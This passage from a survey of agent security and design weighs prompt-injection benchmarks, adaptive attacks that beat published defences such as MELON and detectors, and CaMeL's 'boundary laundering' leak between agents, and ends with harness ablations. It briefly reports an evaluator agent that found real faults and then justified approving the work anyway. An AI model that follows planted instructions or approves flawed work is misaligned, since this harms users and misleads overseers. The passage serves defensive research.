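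The Shade tests are harsher than most real situations. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, while a real attacker rarely knows the details of the target and risks discovery with each attempt. But AgentDojo and similar benchmarks use simulated tools and a limited set of tasks, so they can miss weaknesses in a company's own tools, permissions and data.

Small tests add statistical uncertainty. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses 20 scenarios to study whether an attack works better early or late in a series of tool calls. It counts an attack as successful when the attacker's target text appears in the details of an action the agent requests. With 20 scenarios, each one changes the success rate by five percentage points, and a measured rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 16%.

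The kitchen shop could test its agent by planting false notices in invented orders and connecting the refund tool to a test account. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the shop could be 95% confident that the success rate for that kind of attack was below about 1%. With a success rate just under 1%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one refund.

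## Tests of defences, and the security guidance built on them

The kitchen shop can respond to a 1% attack success rate by trying to lower it, either by choosing a model trained to ignore planted instructions or by adding a filter that screens what the model reads. Alternatively, it can accept that some attacks will fool the model and limit what they can do, for example with code that lets the refund tool pay only the card used for the order. A limit in code works no matter how persuasive the attack is, but it may also stop the agent from doing useful work, so a fair test has to measure both security and completed tasks.

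### Training, prompts and filters

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic attack program with little computing power. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

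In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better candidates. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts. The reinforcement-learning version retrains the attacking model on what worked. A third version uses the target model's internals to calculate which changes would help, though the researchers consider this method unreliable. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

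| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to follow the user, not instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a detector | Over 90% each |
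| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The four defences missing from the table did no better. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model misbehave.

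The attack on MELON shows why knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request, on the assumption that a planted instruction will trigger the same tool call whatever the user has asked for. With this information, the search program found texts that took effect only in the run with the real request, so the second run did not reveal the attack.

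Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, when the defence was a detector, its confidence score after each attempt. Someone writing to the kitchen shop would never see that score. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. They still recommend detectors, which take few resources to run, for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

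*AutoDojo* (2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, which did not know which defence was in place and learned only whether each attempt succeeded. The attacker had six rounds to improve its text, which had to work on agents with different user requests. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, these adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time, while the fixed attacks never succeeded. The adaptive rate was 52.4% without any defence, so PIGuard cut it by nearly half. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive rate with PIGuard was only 4.6%.

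The model can also make a defence look better than it is. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that agent would seem to work.

Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". On those tasks, 54.2% of adaptive attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% on tasks where the user had specified everything. An attacker's text doesn't have to look like an instruction in these cases, because the agent is already looking for things to do. The refund agent's task is similar, because its standing instruction is to deal with whatever a customer has written.

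Filters also remove text the agent needs. In the same tests, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the number of tasks the agent solved when there was no attack by a quarter to a half. A filter for the kitchen shop would have to let through "please refund my card", which is both an instruction from a stranger and the reason for the ticket.

### Designs that limit what an attack can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that models will remain vulnerable. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, each of which restricts what the agent can do.

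| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong choice from the menu |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about a document the attacker controls |
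| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text and returns values the planner cannot see | Corrupt those values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside data | Corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The agent deletes the user's message once it has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query |

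For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. An action selector could safely send the kitchen shop's customers a returns form, but it could not determine how to handle an order that shipped in two parcels, because it never receives the order lookup's result. Plan-then-execute would let the agent use that result, but neither it nor the planner in *PlanGuard* protects against a malicious ticket.

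The case for these designs rests on their structure and is illustrated with ten example applications. It shows what an attacker cannot do if the developer builds the system correctly. Experiments are needed to measure how much useful work the agent can still do, and most of the evidence on this concerns one system, CaMeL.

### The refund agent under CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that CaMeL also tracks where every value came from. This tracking is needed because an attacker who cannot choose the tool may still be able to choose the amount or recipient of a payment.

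CaMeL needs a trusted request to start from. For the refund agent, this has to come from the shop, such as "Handle ticket 4127 under our returns policy", with the policy attached. The customer's ticket is treated as outside data.

1. A planning model reads the shop's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket or the order. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
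3. Where the program needs a fact from the ticket, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks those tags and allows or refuses the call.

A simplified program for the shop might look like this:

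```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
order = look_up_order(ticket)
opened = reader_model("Has the customer opened the item?", ticket)

if opened and order.days_since_delivery > 30:
    issue_store_credit(order.customer, order.price)
elif order.days_since_delivery <= 60:
    refund_card(order.card, order.price)
else:
    send_to_staff(ticket)
```

The program correctly issues store credit for the kettle, which was opened and was delivered 41 days ago. The fake notice in the whisk order has no effect because the planning model has already finished when the lookup returns the notice, and no step in the program checks delivery instructions.

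The tags protect against a different trick. Suppose a customer writes "please refund to this other card instead", and the planning model has written a program that takes the card number from the ticket. The tag would show that the number came from a customer's message. If the shop's policy allows refunds only to cards in its own payment records, the interpreter would refuse the refund call.

This works only if the tags are detailed enough. An order record contains a price set by the shop and delivery instructions typed by the customer. If a lookup tool tagged the whole record as the shop's own data, the customer's text would be trusted as much as the price. The shop also has to write the policies, and *AutoDojo* describes CaMeL as immune to reworded attacks only where those policies are correct.

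An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. They could get a card refund on day 41 by using a planted instruction or a simple lie to make the second model treat an opened kettle as unopened. The loss would be at most the price of the order, because the program has no branch that pays more.

CaMeL doesn't prevent mistakes that occur without an attack either. The planning model could overlook the distinction between opened and unopened goods, as the agent did in the original kettle run, and write a program that refunds every card within 60 days. A developer would at least find that mistake more easily in an if-statement than in a working note.

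Using Python makes it harder to prove a program safe before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points to features that hinder strong guarantees about information flow, such as dynamic typing, where a variable's type is determined only at runtime. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before execution.

### How much work the protected agent can do

A defence can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with no defence and 30.0% with CaMeL, while attack success fell from 30.7% to zero. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

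AgentDojo is a fairly easy test for a design that plans in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. All 60 of their own tasks require this, and also contain outside instructions that the agent has to follow. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The DRIFT and Progent designs can adjust an agent's permissions or plan during the run.

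| Defence | Tasks solved without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL solved none of the tasks with any of the four main models. Its zero for successful attacks is little evidence of security, since an agent that gets nothing done is hard to exploit. The tasks include requests such as "John just sent me an email about updating our repository, follow his instructions", and no planning model can write a program for that request without reading John's e-mail. A refund agent's work is more predictable, so using CaMeL might cause the kitchen shop's agent to fail far fewer tasks.

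Li and colleagues consider training the more practical approach, because Meta SecAlign solved 55.0% of the tasks and let through 9.0% of attacks. But they used only one fixed style of attack. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search defeated Meta SecAlign 96% of the time on AgentDojo, so 9.0% is closer to a best case.

Some newer designs reduce task completion less on easier tasks. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace that value back to the user. In *AutoDojo*'s main tests, ROPE and Progent each lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks on them succeeded at most 11% of the time in any category of task. Progent's far worse result in the table shows how much such findings depend on the benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of tools in that benchmark, which made it hard to decide which ones to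 allow, and to errors that built up over long runs.

*AgentSys* separates the agent's memory into isolated levels. It reports that, with GPT-4o-mini, the agent solved 64.4% of AgentDojo tasks, no fewer than without the defence, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

Most of these comparisons come from teams with a competing design. *AgentSys* presents its own system, some of Li's team helped to build DRIFT and PIGuard, and *AutoDojo* shares researchers with ROPE. By contrast, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), one of whom helped to create CaMeL, describe its loss of utility as comparatively modest in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for AgentDojo, where a better program would solve more tasks, but it would not help with John's e-mail.

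### When protected agents talk to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several protected agents work together. They built a system in which a main agent gets data from a database agent and passes it to a notification agent. Each agent ran under CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as the model and no additional policies. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

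The main agent and the database agent ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. The main agent then inserted the database text into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, because it came from its "user", and wrote a program with an extra step that e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The kitchen shop's accounts agent would be exposed in the same way.

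The proposed protocol, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because the last two figures are so close, the attack on the job applicants' data is a better argument for the protocol. It shows that the gap exists, even if ordinary attacks rarely exploit it. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

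### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A small team may not want to build an interpreter that tracks every value. A simpler rule is to restrict which permissions an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack.

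The trifecta is about stolen data. An attacker who wants an undeserved refund needs no private data, only an agent that reads tickets and can pay. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

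An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as human approval. The refund agent reads strangers' tickets (A), has access to orders and payments (B), and can send money (C). It needs A and B to handle refunds, so the controls have to apply to C. Staff could approve each payment, or the agent could prepare refunds for another system to check.

A developer can apply the rule by reading a list of permissions, without running any attacks. However, the rule treats each permission as either present or absent, while real permissions vary in how much they allow. A tool that can pay only the card used for an order, up to the order's price, is much less dangerous than one that can pay anybody. Meta's examples allow for this by restricting what a tool can do, but the rule doesn't specify how restricted a tool has to be before C no longer applies.

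Meta counts the properties within a session, which ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context, but a note saved to memory can carry a malicious instruction into a later session. That session could appear to satisfy the rule if the shop forgot to count the agent's own notes as untrustworthy input.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails." Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning blindly. None of the three measures how often users do this. Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples and presents it as a supplement to ordinary security principles, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs.

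### Published guidance

OWASP, a community best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, drew on more than 100 contributors for its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, which identifies the most critical risks and offers advice on reducing them. The list can help the kitchen shop decide what to examine, but it is a consensus of experts, not a standard that an agent passes or fails. An endorser quoted in the release announcement (OWASP, 2025) praises the "remarkably quick turnaround" and notes that agents in production are still at an early stage, so there is reason to expect the list to change.

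In the United States, official standards were at an earlier stage in early 2026. In January, NIST (2026), the national standards institute, requested information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. In February it launched a programme to develop standards and guidance. The programme covers security, agents' identity and their ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Neither step set requirements for developers to test against.

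Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) bases its advice more directly on experiments. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* links to Nasr and colleagues' study and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted program that a less privileged person can trick into misusing its powers. The NCSC suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The centre's practical steps follow a European baseline standard for AI security, ETSI TS 104 223, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

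The longest of these documents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced its release on 1 May. The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations, and the most restrictive is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Each organisation decides what counts as low risk, so the kitchen shop could reasonably argue that an $84 refund is low risk or that it isn't.

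One of the document's scenarios involves a support-ticket agent much like the shop's. An attacker compromises an outside scheduling component that received broad access when the system started. The agent keeps relying on that permission, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack doesn't require any text that fools a model. The remedy is ordinary security work, which means checking permissions again for each request and keeping the agents apart.

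A few of the recommendations are specific enough to test. A developer can check that an agent has no write access to its own logs, or that the system rejects any agent missing from a register. Others give no criterion for success, such as the advice to ensure that the system "correctly interprets intent before execution". The agencies warn that methods for evaluating agents are immature, and that the gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their further reading list is mostly standards and other guidance, so readers have to look elsewhere for experiments that test the advice.

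| Recommendation from the agencies | Can the shop test it? | What experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs for prompt injection | Yes, but the result depends on the attacker | Adaptive attacks usually get through; simple ones often don't |
| Fix the control flow so that agents cannot leave their authorised task | Yes, by looking for tool calls outside the plan | Strong protection, with large losses on open-ended tasks |
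| Have a second agent check new tasks against policy | Yes, with planted bad plans | Mixed: a critic in *PlanFlip* let through between 4% and 69% of attacks |
| Limit each agent to the permissions it needs | Yes, from the permissions and the code | Limits the damage by design, as long as the code is correct |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Partly: code can show that the agent waits, not that the person checks | The defence tests above did not measure it |

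The lack of evidence on human approval matters because both Meta and the agencies rely on it for the riskiest actions. In their tests of AgentDyn, Li and colleagues told the agents to continue without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to ask and so completed fewer tasks. The kitchen shop could test human approval itself by mixing invented bad refunds into the approval queue and counting how many its staff reject.

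## Experiments comparing simple and elaborate designs

The refund agent's plan and its review each add a model call to every ticket. To see whether they are worthwhile, the kitchen shop would have to compare how often the agent gets refunds right with and without them.

### What an ablation costs

The shop could run an ablation, removing the plan or the review and repeating the same tests. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the result would apply only to the configuration the shop started from, because components interact. A review might add nothing to an agent whose plan already lists the right checks, but help an agent without a plan a lot. To cover every case, the shop would have to test every combination, which for five optional components means 2⁵ = 32 configurations.

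Each combination also takes many runs. To tell a success rate p₁ from a success rate p₂, each design needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% and 70%, the formula gives about 350 runs per design. All 32 combinations would take about 11,200 runs, or more than $22,000 at $2 a run.

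Two approaches can reduce the number of runs needed. If both designs attempt the same tasks and their outcomes differ on only 20% of them, about 155 tasks are enough to detect the same difference. A team that wants only each component's average effect across all 32 combinations can use every run to estimate all five effects, so it needs about 700 runs in total. But an average can hide interactions, and detecting a 10-point interaction between two components takes about four times as many runs.

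Many published comparisons use samples that are too small. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared a multi-agent design for tax decisions (83.0% correct) with a single agent on a similar token budget (76.5%). With a sample of only 40, it could not rule out that the larger budget explained the difference.

### Testing every combination

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, a small Llama model did best with tools alone. It scored 0.233 over ten repetitions, where 1 means a perfect match with the correct answers, compared with 0.177 with all five components. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model did best with tools, structured reasoning and reflection. It got 43% correct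 with that combination, 24% with all five components and 22% with tools alone.

The table shows each component's Shapley value, which averages its contribution over all the combinations.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

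Tool use has such a large lead partly because the agent submitted its answers through a tool, so versions without tools had no proper way to answer. Planning may do badly because the agent had at most four steps per question, which left little to plan.

Liu emphasises that in every setting some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all 32 combinations were equally good, one of the other 31 would come out on top 97% of the time by chance. The ten repetitions on HotpotQA are more convincing, because the difference remains significant (p = 0.046) even after excluding the run in which Liu first saw it.

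Liu also argues that a developer who starts with tools alone and adds one component at a time could not find the best combination for GSM8K, because every first addition lowers the score. But in Liu's results, adding reflection raises the score from 22% to 33%, so the search would have continued and could have reached the best combination.

The penalty for extra components may also be limited to small models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Liu's eight combinations all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components neither helped nor hurt.

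In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values differently. Their agent has separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and a small Llama model runs all four by default. The researchers measured success for all 16 combinations of modules running either this model or a stronger one. Their full test set contains more than 1,500 tasks. The table shows how many percentage points Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the stronger model, contributed in each module.

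| Task | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 65.4 |
| Theorem proving | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 79.8 |
| Operating a computer terminal | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 59.8 |
| Booking flights | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Online shopping | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 | 6.2 |

Reflection contributes little in any row, which means that using Claude instead of the small Llama model as the reviewer barely helped. The agent might still do worse without a review, because the Llama model reflected whenever Claude did not. The reflection values are also unstable. When the researchers changed the default model, only 58% of pairs of tested models kept their order on reflection, little better than chance, compared with 92% on reasoning.

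### Reflection with and without outside feedback

In 2023, researchers found that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) still cites such failures and distinguishes correcting a wrong answer from preserving a right one. A review that catches many mistakes can still do harm if it also makes correct answers wrong.

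Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a condition for agents that revise their answers after reading one another's, and the same arithmetic works for a single review. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p, and the review corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability s. The success rate then changes by

(1 − p)c − ps

which is positive only if p is below c/(c + s). If a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. An agent that is right 60% of the time improves to 66%, while one that is right 90% of the time drops to 84%.

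Better models can therefore gain less from the same review. They may also be worse at correcting the mistakes they still make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that when small models try to correct themselves, their accuracy falls once their reasoning exceeds a certain length.

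Outside feedback, such as a test result or a policy document, gives the reviewer a reason to change a wrong answer and leave a right one alone. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested helper agents with two open models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that had to write a new version of an existing program. One set of helpers studied how the original program behaved, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the submission, which raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. General-purpose helpers for jobs such as writing tests and repairing defects lowered both scores. The successful helpers also suited the task better, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

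Feedback from the conversation can help a customer-service agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites work in which a verifier that checks the agent against the dialogue raised the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. By contrast, in replay experiments by Luan and colleagues, agents that reflected on a failed output before restarting did no better than those that restarted without reflecting.

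### When a team of agents helps

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team does both. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers. The researchers matched the total number of iterations between single agents and teams, so a single agent got more rounds than each member of a team.

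| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third examines operations. Crafting has no such natural division. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the crafting to another, and the inventory check to a third, even though every agent could already see the inventory. Each message between them used part of the budget.

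Averaged over all tasks, the teams lowered performance by 0.3% and used many more tokens. A centralised team had about a third as many successes per token as a single agent, and a hybrid team about a fifth.

The study's most quoted figures are its error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are not counts of wrong answers, which could not rise 17-fold because the single agents already failed 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues put the amplification in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

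They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases, though each case used only 20 tasks. The 45% comes from the ratio of two regression coefficients, 0.040 and 0.236. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data are also consistent with very different thresholds.

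Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where an agent has to follow a policy while a customer supplies information bit by bit. They compared a single agent with a team of agents: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy adviser. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations with six smaller models, the team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average (95% interval 12 to 44). It scored lower in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task area that passed the researchers' basic validity checks, and the same in the other. The budget cap explains part of the gap. Without a cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

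The kitchen shop might want such a team to prevent wrong refunds, but the policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. Instead, more conversations ended with the budget used up or nothing done. But the design had a serious flaw. The orchestrator never received the tool descriptions, and the database agent followed only about a quarter of its instructions to change records exactly as they were written. The researchers had prepared a fix but did not rerun the experiment with it, so a better-built team might do much better. The results also depended on the simulated customer. In the tied case, a different one gave the team a 10-point lead.

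### Comparing designs on the same budget

A team of agents makes many model calls, so it can beat a single call just by making more attempts. To control for this, a researcher can sample several independent answers from one model and take the most common one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared teams with both kinds of baseline in nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single call, the team had no advantage over the sampled answers. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents given several samples or a matched budget.

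In one of those studies, a single call was right 67.0% of the time. A simple vote on the answers five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. After the debate, which used more compute, the agents were right only 71.5% of the time.

An equal-cost comparison would give the vote even more samples. For K agents that debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates the number of independent samples that use the same number of tokens as

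k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 samples.

Voting works best on questions with one short answer. The kitchen shop would have to vote before issuing a refund, by sampling five decisions before step 6 and paying only what the majority chose. If the model misread the policy one time in four, independently each time, most of the five decisions would be wrong about 10% of the time. Voting would not help if the policy's wording misled the model every time.

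Matching budgets is difficult in practice. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same allowance of thinking tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent scored higher at 1,000 tokens (55.1% to 50.7%) and at 10,000 (54.7% to 51.6%), but the team scored much higher at 100 (46.2% to 33.3%). At that limit, the team also wrote 527 visible words per question, compared with 138 for the single agent. The team's advantage at 100 tokens may therefore have come from doing more of its thinking in visible text, which the budget did not count.

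### Minimal and elaborate coding agents

Coding agents allow a more direct comparison, because developers often test the same model in very different harnesses. The usual minimal harness is mini-SWE-agent, a loop that gives the model a command line and its full history. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with the full-featured harness OpenHands, a difference of four problems. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own setup.

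Whether weaker or stronger models gain more from a complex design can depend on the task. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a more complex product, on ten open models. On software repair, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. When the models had to write a whole program, only the strongest ones consistently did better with OpenCode. The researchers then added five components to mini-SWE-agent: file tools, planning, context compression, helper agents, and written procedures that the model could load when needed.

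| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent with all five additions | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| OpenCode | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.3% | 52.8% |

The five additions closed most of the gap while using 16% and 7% more input tokens, so the gain did not come mainly from a larger token budget. In one task, the minimal agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the extended agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%.

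Not all the additions helped on their own. Context compression lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements the model needed later. It also cut input tokens by 54% and 77%, so a developer on a tight budget might still prefer it.

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed components from their own harness and recorded the cost of each run. In the command-line version, the agent still planned but had no special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The last column of the table shows the cost per task divided by the success rate on SWE-bench Verified.

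| Model | Design | Solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | Full | 25.2% | $0.09 | $0.36 |
| | No planning | 13.6% | $0.02 | $0.15 |
| | Command line | 10.2% | $0.03 | $0.29 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Full | 65.8% | $2.33 | $3.54 |
| | No planning | 67.8% | $3.31 | $4.88 |
| | Command line | 69.4% | $1.11 | $1.60 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Full | 68.6% | $3.14 | $4.58 |
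| | No planning | 69.0% | $4.65 | $6.74 |
| | Command line | 45.4% | $1.72 | $3.79 |

Planning nearly doubled the number of problems the smallest model solved, and reduced the share of its runs that ended before it had edited a file from 69% to 28%. The two strongest models solved about as many problems with or without planning, but planning cut their costs by roughly 30%, largely because they spent less time rechecking finished work.

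The largest Nemotron model did best with the command line alone, which cost less than half as much as the full design. Mistral solved far fewer problems with the command line alone, although it did better with it on a second benchmark of terminal tasks. The right amount of harness therefore differs even between models with similar scores.

A minimal harness can also be a poor fit for a task. *AutoLab* (2026), which asks agents to keep improving a program's performance, had to rewrite mini-SWE-agent's prompt because models tended to submit too early. A good harness also does not make up for a weaker model. In *RIFT* (2026), where agents reconstruct simulated physical scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.1 with Claude Code, while three other models using the same harness averaged between 18.0 and 43.8.

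### Anthropic's harness, part by part

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described building and then simplifying a harness for writing whole applications. It had three agents: a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the running application to look for faults. The generator worked on one feature per sprint, and before each sprint it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished.

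The engineer had both this harness and a single agent, each running Claude Opus 4.5, build a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. The harness, which cost more than 20 times as much, planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game the engineer could play, though it had some faults in the physics and a wall too high to jump over.

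The evaluator took several rounds of tuning. In early runs, it found real problems, then justified approving the work anyway. The engineer checked its logs for judgements that differed from the engineer's own and changed its prompt. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. A radical cut reduced performance and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one component at a time. The results of this method are easier to interpret, but it can miss parts that back each other up. Repairing one error at a time in a run that contains two has a similar limitation.

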